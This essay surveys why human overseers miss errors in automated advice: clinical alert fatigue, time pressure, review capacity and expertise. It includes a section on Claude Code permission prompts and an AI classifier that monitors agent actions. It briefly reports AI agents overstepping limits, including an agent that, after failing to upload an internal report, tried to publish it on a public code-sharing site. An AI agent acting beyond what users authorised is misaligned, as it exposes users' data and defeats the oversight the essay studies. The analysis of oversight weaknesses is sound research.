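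Screening out trivial alerts in advance seems to help, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied primary care practices that had done this. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts, which is high for this field. The researchers then sampled overrides from the 62 doctors who overrode most often and found 68.2% appropriate. The rest included overrides of warnings about drug combinations that could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage the heart.

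An override also doesn't always mean the doctor ignored the alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may click past a warning and then order an electrocardiogram or stop one of the drugs. The software records this as an override even though the doctor acted on the warning.

### Workload, repetition and habit

Alerts could cause fatigue in at least two ways. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes cognitive overload, in which a clinician has too much information to sort, from desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to an alert weakens the response to it. An overloaded clinician needs fewer useless alerts or simpler work, while a desensitised one might respond to an alert that looks new.

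They tested both ideas on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 1,000 drug alerts.

Having more patients or more appointments made no detectable difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. But their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each extra reminder per appointment, and by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

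This fits overload from uninformative alerts, but overrides of repeated alerts are hard to interpret. When clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. They may have stopped reading the alerts, or they may have seen no reason to change their first decision.

Ancker and colleagues found no support for desensitisation. Acceptances peaked early and then fell for only one of six newly introduced reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and in an earlier trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

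In *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022) tracked an alert about whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, starting from its first day at a hospital campus in Singapore. The alert reappeared whenever a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone either gave a reason for keeping the catheter or ordered its removal. The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts, and dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth, and the pattern was similar for interns and senior specialists.

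To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score H, which starts at 0 and moves a little with each response:

new H = old H + α(a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise H from 0 to 0.65. One proper response lowers it only to 0.59, and another dismissal raises it to 0.63. A rise of one standard deviation in H was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of the doctor dismissing the next alert, depending on α, even after the researchers controlled for stable differences between doctors.

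A quick response to an alert doesn't prove carelessness. If the wording never changes, a doctor who has read the alert once needs only to recognise it. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many said they could identify an alert from its title or colour and didn't feel fatigued by these alerts. Responding by habit becomes a problem when the contents vary. One doctor described dismissing a familiar type of alert as irrelevant without remembering which drugs it named.

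### Fewer alerts or more distinct ones

If too many alerts cause the problem, then removing some should help. It does, but by less than hospitals have hoped.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used to run its own prescribing software, which sorted drug interactions into three tiers. The software blocked orders for the most dangerous combinations. For the middle tier, it interrupted doctors and required a reason to continue. The least severe warnings appeared as a line of text that needed no response. In 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system, set up so that every alert interrupted the doctor and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. The alerts came at the end of the ordering process, often several at once, and doctors could dismiss the whole batch with one click.

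In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) compared the six months before and after a switch to a commercial electronic health record. Interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of middle-tier alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, although the earlier software had given doctors no choice but to accept them.

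The new system also warned about more trivial interactions, which doctors might reasonably override. But acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. For example, doctors accepted 31.7% of warnings about combining the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin before the change, and 17.9% after it.

In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the least severe alerts unless a doctor asked for them. This halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. One reason may be that doctors still saw warnings about doses, allergies and duplicate drugs, so the total number of medication alerts fell by only a fifth. By contrast, when the hospital first introduced tiers in its old software, acceptance of middle-tier alerts rose from 10% to 29%. Wright and colleagues therefore think the loss of clear tiers, along with other changes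 to how doctors worked with the alerts, lowered acceptance more than the number of alerts did. That is plausible, but so much changed at once in 2015 that nobody can say how much each feature contributed.

In 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of orders that triggered any alert dropped from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The hospital had hoped doctors would also pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but they accepted duplicate-drug alerts exactly as often as before and allergy alerts slightly less often.

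The raw counts are less encouraging than the percentages. Among orders that triggered only an interaction alert, acceptance rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of orders that clinicians withdrew fell from 398 to 175. Perhaps this drop didn't matter, since many of the earlier withdrawals must have concerned milder interactions. The rise in acceptance may also not be evidence that doctors paid more attention, because the remaining alerts were the severe ones, which doctors may have accepted more often all along.

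Making alerts impossible to override avoids the problem of fatigue, but it also prevents doctors from using their judgement when the software is wrong. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that was nearly impossible to override and caused clinically important delays in treatment.

### Permission prompts for coding agents

AI coding agents have created the same problem for programmers. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs commands on a user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. A prompt that appears for nearly every action, safe or dangerous, is in effect an alert with a false-alarm rate close to 100%, so it doesn't help the user tell which commands need a closer look.

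Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people use these prompts. The company was about to make "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks each action, blocks the risky ones and lets the rest go ahead without asking the user.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were taking part in a coding study and being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Once per tester, partway through the session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

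The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

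| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could veto a command, together they would block 943, or 89.6%, which is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The gain is small partly because testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have blocked about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands that were hard for the classifier were probably hard for people too.

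Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so nobody can calculate their d' and criterion. If they refused about 3% of them, the rate at which real users refuse prompts in general, their d' would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. Someone with the same d' and a neutral criterion would catch about 65% of the dangerous commands. This is only a guess because it combines data from testers and real users, but it suggests that the testers could have done much better by looking harder or objecting more readily.

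The study's results should be read with caution. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, a week before the new default took effect. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, which probably made them less careful than a programmer at work, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each person received only one seeded command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and part of it could be due to differences in who ended up in long sessions.

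The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The same account calls auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. None of this comes close to closing the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but the experiment measured people clicking through routine prompts, and someone examining one important change might do much better.

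### Which decisions people review

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of habitual approval, since most commands are safe. Many users also choose not to see the prompts, which is more telling. Anthropic found that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode.

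The same people reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users can reject a safe plan just to get one closer to what they want, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are 13 times as careful with plans as with commands. But it is hard to find fault with a plan without reading it, so people evidently read many of them. Plans also come up much less often than commands, and users can compare them with a goal they already have in mind, whereas judging a shell command may require working out what it would do to files they have never opened.

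This is a reason to ask people to approve plans and leave most individual commands to software. But agents can take steps that weren't in the plan. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, a step that nobody reviewing the plan beforehand would have seen.

A classifier can cover some of this gap and make the remaining prompts worth reading. Suppose 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's earlier tests. It would flag about 8 of the dangerous commands and 40 safe ones. A user who saw only the flagged commands would get about 48 prompts instead of 10,000, and about one in six would be for a dangerous command, but she would not see the two dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

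Still, people can miss a lot even when they have only a few items to review. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Some had done so deliberately because the task didn't matter much. Others noticed only afterwards, for example when an AI had cited an article that did not exist. One user said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user only typed "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

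They then gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke a stated requirement. For example, one program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

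Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after they had seen their first results. In 65 of 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required one, but they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. They obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and misread it in five of those. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

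In another two of the six tasks, the code visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. Some of the junior doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues described something similar. Making a mistake had broken their habit of clicking through alerts, but one said the automatic clicking came back after a while without another mishap.

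## Time pressure and the volume of work

A reviewer who means to read every output carefully will still miss errors if she has to hurry. The less time people take over a decision, the more often they get it wrong, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration of this effect in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with how long they took to answer.

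### Why haste favours the AI's answer

The dominant explanation, according to Heitz, is that people gather evidence bit by bit and decide once they have enough. A single glance at a scan can mislead, but the noise averages out over many glances. A hurried radiologist settles for less evidence, so she decides more cases on chance impressions. A rival theory held that people under a deadline mix careful decisions with pure guesses. They do guess in very easy tasks, but when Swensson set aside the likely guesses in a harder one, accuracy still varied with time.

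A person's threshold is the amount of evidence she requires before deciding either way. The criterion, c, instead measures which way she leans. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same theory to advice. In their account, a decision also depends on how fast the evidence builds up and on the starting point, which is closer to "accept" for someone who already expects the advice to be right.

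Suppose the radiologist knows that 95% of the AI's drafts are sound. She approves a draft once she is 99% sure it is sound, and rejects it once she is 99% sure it is wrong. If r is the share of drafts she rejects, then 99% of those are wrong, along with 1% of the ones she approves, and the two groups must add up to the 5% that are wrong overall:

0.99r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.05

So r is about 4.1%, and her rejections include 81% of the AI's errors. If she needs to be only 97% sure, she catches 41% of them. If 95% is enough, she can approve every draft without reading it, because the AI's record already makes her that sure.

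The theory also gives the time she needs, if evidence arrives at a steady rate. The table assumes that she takes three minutes on average to become 99% sure:

| Certainty required | Average time per draft | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 minutes | 98% |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 81% |
| 98% | 1 minute 45 seconds | 61% |
| 97% | 1 minute | 41% |
| Just over 96% | 29 seconds | 22% |
| 95% | None | 0% |

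Real radiologists don't weigh evidence this neatly. But the calculation shows that, besides adding random mistakes, haste biases a radiologist towards the answer she started with, which in this case is the AI's.

By the same reasoning, people who reach their own answer first should fall back on it when rushed, and there is some evidence that they do. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered unaided and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less.

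People under time pressure also don't necessarily accept an AI's advice faster than a person's. Van Maanen and colleagues had 46 people judge X-rays for fractures and used on-screen messages to urge them to speed up. Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to advice labelled as AI than to advice labelled as human. In the best-fitting model, this delay came from a higher decision threshold. Participants still agreed with 26% of the wrong advice.

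### Experiments with time limits

*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between time pressure and reliance on AI as robust enough to validate a new measure of reliance. If the measure works, programmers who have one hour to build a web application with AI tools should score higher than those who have four. But relying on an AI more is not the same as accepting more of its errors, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether time pressure makes people accept more errors.

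The clearest evidence of harm comes from Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, in which 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens by following lists of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per patient, and others saw no clock.

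Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, time pressure cut the average time per patient from 76 to 41 seconds and raised the share of wrong or inferior recommendations they adopted from 41% to 59%. Their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1, while the score of people working without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI therefore helped people give good answers quickly, but time pressure made them much worse at catching its bad recommendations.

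Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed the AI's bad recommendations in the first half of the session. In the second half, the group that had followed fewer of them scored higher than either the AI alone or people working without it, even under time pressure.

In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. Over-reliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. This may be partly because people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it disappeared. If radiologists do the same, their reviews may stay rushed for some time after a hospital hurries them through a backlog.

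In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. In 19 of the 280 judgements with the countdown, an expert who had been on the correct side of a 25% cut-off when working alone followed the AI to the wrong side. The count was the same without the countdown, also 19 of 280, or about 7%.

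The mistakes were larger under the countdown, though, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the true value instead of 19.4. Nineteen cases are too few to conclude much from this difference. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight under the countdown, at 0.54 instead of 0.48 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, which may feel quite different from a countdown.

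*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found that automated advice improved accuracy more when people saw a pair of faces for two seconds than when they saw it for ten. The study showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again. Seeing the system's answers raised their average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%.

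When the system was wrong, its verdict lowered accuracy by 44% at two seconds, 45% at five and 31% at ten, relative to people's first answers. These differences were not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The faces also disappeared before the verdict was shown, so participants had to choose between the verdict and their memory, whereas a passport officer can look again.

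Time pressure can even improve the combined performance of a person and an automated aid. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009) describes a simulated drone search for targets in which people with less time depended more on the aid. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) explains that people with plenty of time had often ignored a highly reliable aid and done worse than the aid alone. The follow-up experiment found a smaller benefit for targets that were easy to spot. Such benefits come from people overseeing less, so they are an argument for letting the aid work alone. They give no reason to expect a hurried person to catch its failures.

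Better explanations of automated advice don't seem to make up for having less time to check it. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had people accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More information about the advice helped, but people were still less accurate with 12 seconds than with 25. Time pressure may also increase misses more than false alarms. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Under high pressure, the miss rate was 9.4 percentage points higher and the false alarm rate 4.0 points higher.

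### The review-capacity calculation

An organisation can work out in advance whether its reviewers will have to hurry. If an AI system produces 4,000 outputs a day and each one needs three minutes, the day's review takes 200 hours and needs 25 people working eight hours each. An organisation with four reviewers has 32 hours, which is about 29 seconds per output if nobody takes a break.

The three-minute figure should be based on timing careful reviews of the actual task. The EDPS points out that a person needs less time to confirm that an image shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

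Four reviewers who can't do 200 hours of work have to choose what to skip. Suppose 5% of the outputs, or 200, are wrong, and the reviewers perform as in the table above. They could skim everything, or give three minutes each to the 640 outputs they have time for:

| How the reviewers spend the day | Errors caught (of 200) |
|---|---|
| 29 seconds on every output | About 45 |
| Three minutes on 640 outputs chosen at random | About 26 |
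| Three minutes on 640 outputs picked by software that finds half the errors | About 80 |

Skimming beats the random sample because reviewers catch errors fastest in the first seconds of a review. But this assumes they start learning something at once. If they spend the first 20 seconds opening each file and finding their place, and a three-minute review still catches 81% of errors in the remaining 160 seconds, then skimming catches only about 17 errors and the random sample wins. Choosing the right files to review matters more than either method, although nobody will then look at the 100 errors that the software failed to pick.

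Some jobs allow very little time for each decision. Hua and colleagues cite reported targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. The EDPS describes content moderators who must judge within seconds whether material flagged by software is harmful.

### Bulk decisions and productivity targets

Reviewers can also record a decision without reviewing the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with former executives. It reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected patients' claims without opening their files, even though each rejection was formally a doctor's decision. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said.

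Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, followed this with the account of Debby Day, who had worked at Cigna for nearly 15 years. The company tracked every minute its staff doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Day checked files prepared by nurses, not by an AI, and found wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases. In the file of a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which avoided an almost certain denial. She said her bosses put her on a performance plan and warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. This is a former employee's side of a dispute, but the newborn's file is a good example of an error that a doctor finds only by reading the file.

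A lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 accuses another insurer, UnitedHealth, of a similar practice, using its nH Predict algorithm to deny care. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information.

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme had the same weakness. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

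The theory of evidence gathering predicts this. Heitz reports that when the strength of the evidence stays constant, one threshold for how much evidence to gather before deciding earns the most reward per unit of time, and that people come close to the best threshold even when it changes between blocks of trials. If an employer counts only finished reviews, the best threshold is zero. In the example above, a radiologist who spends three minutes per draft finishes 20 an hour, and one who spends 29 seconds finishes about 125. If the hospital pays by the report, the second earns six times as much while catching about a quarter as many of the errors.

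Targets push hurried reviewers towards whichever decision takes less work. At Cigna, denying was quicker, and Day summed up her bosses' attitude as "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." Approving an AI's draft usually takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a new one, so a target for AI review will mostly push reviewers towards approval unless the employer also credits the time they spend on corrections.

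### Time to intervene

A reviewer may have time to spot an error but not to stop it. In automated driving, takeover time is how long the driver takes to regain control after the car signals for help. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 150 metres during a five-second takeover. A driver who has looked away must first work out what is happening, so quick reflexes aren't enough. The EDPS cites a warning by Methnani and colleagues that designers who assume an immediate takeover risk severe miscoordination.

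When a car gives no warning, as in the 2016 Tesla crash, the driver must already be watching the road. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that distraction had impaired her ability to act in time. It also faulted Uber's system for not doing enough to keep her attention on the road.

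Some processes finish before anyone could react. If an AI agent's command deletes a folder in a tenth of a second, a programmer watching the screen can only see that it has gone. To oversee such actions effectively, an organisation has to either require approval beforehand, which brings back the problem of repeated prompts, or allow more time afterwards for someone to react.

A hold does the second. If a bank's software waits an hour before it sends a payment, a reviewer has an hour to cancel it. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often the payments are wrong (p), what share of the errors she catches during the hold (h), how much each catch saves (L) and what it costs to delay one payment (D):

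p × h × L > D

If 1% of payments are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those, and each catch saves €1,000, then holding every payment for an hour so she can check it saves an average of €5 per payment. The hold is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. But delaying a report of a collapsed lung by an hour could be fatal.

Holding outputs for review doesn't increase the number that people can review. The four people in the earlier example can properly review 640 of each day's 4,000 outputs. If the system holds every output until someone has reviewed it, the queue grows by 3,360 a day. If it releases outputs after 24 hours, 84% go out unreviewed. So a hold works best on the few actions that would do serious damage and can wait.

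Making an action reversible gives people time without slowing the work. If the agent moves the folder to a recycle bin that empties after 30 days, the programmer has a month to notice the mistake instead of a tenth of a second. The only harm is what happens before she restores the folder, which may be small. But an action that looks reversible can still do significant harm before it is reversed. The EDPS describes a system that picks out people for arrest and search. Police release some of them after a person has assessed the match, but by then the police have already arrested and searched them.

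## Expertise and its loss through disuse

Even with enough time, an overseer must know enough to recognise an error. A radiologist who checks an AI's work can draw on three kinds of expertise. **Task skill** is the ability to read the scan herself. **Failure knowledge** is knowing where this AI goes wrong, for example that it tends to miss rib fractures. **Intervention skill** is the ability to judge when a doubt is strong enough to justify overruling the AI.

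In signal detection terms, task skill raises d', and intervention skill sets the criterion correctly. Failure knowledge can do both, because an overseer who has it knows where to look and how suspicious to be. People can have one kind of expertise without the others. An expert radiologist who has never used the software knows nothing about its faults, while an engineer who helped build it may know them well but be unable to read a scan.

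Few experiments measure any of these directly. Most use time in the job as a measure of task skill, which it may not be.

### Experience and wrong advice

The best-known evidence that experience helps comes from breast imaging. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

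| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was good, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have concluded that experience made no difference. With bad advice, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

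*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The radiologists also gained false failure knowledge from the opening run of ten correct suggestions, which led them to believe the system was reliable just before it began making errors. Because nobody rated the mammograms without advice, the results don't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have got right alone.

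In most smaller studies, experienced people were less swayed by bad advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with and without the AI. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers.

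Other studies found that experience made little or no difference. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that among 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited from AI help. The study measured the overall effect of the help, which is not the same as how well radiologists catch the AI's errors. Experience also had no effect in an experiment on diagnosing heart sounds with AI advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counted nine studies in which AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more, and two in which it helped experts more.

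In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested students and trained passport officers on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software lists faces from a large database that resemble the applicant's, and a person decides whether any of them belongs to the applicant. Students made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. The passport officers did no better, even though they used the system every day.

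### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the tasks were. Suppose an AI labels scans and is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should overrule it only when her own evidence outweighs odds of nine to one. The formula for the best criterion then gives the share of the AI's errors that she catches:

| Reviewer's d' | Accuracy when working alone | AI errors caught |
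|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | Almost none |
| 1 | 69% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 24% |
| 2 | 84% | 46% |
| 3 | 93% | 78% |

(The accuracy column assumes that normal and abnormal scans are equally common, and the last column assumes that her evidence is independent of the AI's.)

On a very hard task, experience might raise a reviewer's unaided accuracy from 60% to 69%, and she would still catch almost no errors. On an easier task, if experience raised her accuracy from 69% to 84%, she would catch ten times as many errors as before. Two well-run experiments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about experience only because one used harder cases.

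Passport officers probably did no better than students because they get little feedback. The difficulty of the task can't explain the result, since people can still improve somewhat at a hard task. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* found that length of service did not predict accuracy in any of its three tests, and noted that officers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. An officer who lets an impostor through may never hear about it, so 20 years of practice teach her little. A radiologist who suspects cancer often finds out whether she was right, because the patient has a biopsy.

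Experienced people may also know things that the AI doesn't. For example, a doctor may override an allergy warning because they know the patient has taken the drug safely before. An experiment that gives the person and the AI only the same image removes this advantage.

Resistance to bad advice can also come from a general distrust of AI rather than from skill. A doctor who ignores all AI advice will reject the correct suggestions along with the wrong ones. In the same review of AI-assisted decisions, four of five studies of attitudes found that experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful.

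*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, scored how far wrong AI advice misled clinicians. A score above 1 meant that the AI was pulling them towards wrong diagnoses. Medical students scored 1.4, and clinicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. The experienced clinicians were also less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad.

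Experts did less well in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer). When the AI's suggestion was correct, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one, and less likely to change a wrong diagnosis to a right one. These experts had task skill but lacked intervention skill, at least with this AI.

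Of the three kinds of expertise, the evidence for predicting who catches errors is strongest for task skill, but years in the job are a poor guide to that skill unless the work provides feedback. Failure knowledge may matter as much. Previous use of AI tools didn't predict who benefited among the 140 radiologists, but familiarity with AI in general is different from knowing one system's weak points. Intervention skill is the hardest to judge, because an experiment must include both right and wrong advice to distinguish it from distrust.

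### Selecting overseers by test

If years of service don't show who is good at the job, an employer can test people. The case for testing is clearest in face matching, where ability varies widely. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person gets 10–30% of judgements wrong, depending on the test, but some people are consistently near perfect and others barely beat chance.

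In a study published in February 2026, David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face recognition test and compared human judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six algorithms (CU Boulder Today, *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?*, 2026). People who scored higher on the test agreed more with the algorithms. The difference was at least 15%, depending on the algorithm (University of Notre Dame, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*). Dobolyi argues that organisations need to measure how good their human reviewers are, just as they would measure an AI model.

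That seems right, but the study measured how often people agreed with algorithms, not how often they caught the algorithms' errors. Agreeing with an accurate algorithm is a sign of ability, but a reviewer who agreed with it on every pair of faces would catch none of its errors. An employer who picked reviewers for their agreement with the AI might end up with people who make the same mistakes. A better test would mix pairs the AI had judged wrongly with pairs it had judged correctly, so that people who reject everything don't pass.

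*Super‐recognizers*, a review named after people with exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, estimates the benefit of selecting staff with a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance on the job. Hiring only people who score more than one standard deviation above average would cut errors from 25% to about 17%. A cut-off of two standard deviations would cut errors by about 12 percentage points, but only two or three of every 100 applicants would pass.

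A simple formula gives nearly the same figures:

gain = r × i × s

Here r is the correlation between the test and the job, i is how far above average the chosen people score on the test (in standard deviations), and s is the spread of performance on the job. People above the one-deviation cut-off score about 1.5 deviations above average. With r at 0.5 and s at 10 percentage points, the gain is 7.6 points. With r at 0.2, it would be about 3 points. A selection test therefore needs to resemble the real work, and a general intelligence test or an interview may be a poor substitute.

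Even the better result leaves one error in six, and *Super‐recognizers* concludes that selection alone can't solve the problem. It reports that pooling several people's answers can bring comparable gains.

### Training overseers

Some abilities may not be trainable. James Dunn, who studies super-recognisers, says in Biometric Update's *Human super recognizers teach AI how to recognize faces in new study* that ordinary people can't teach themselves to see faces as super-recognisers do. The passport officers' existing training also hadn't improved their face matching.

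But more demanding training may work. In an experiment described by UNSW (2018), 87 professional facial examiners, 13 untrained super-recognisers, and 84 people with neither advantage rated very difficult pairs of faces. As a group, the examiners outperformed the people with neither advantage. Talented people may be more likely to become examiners, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

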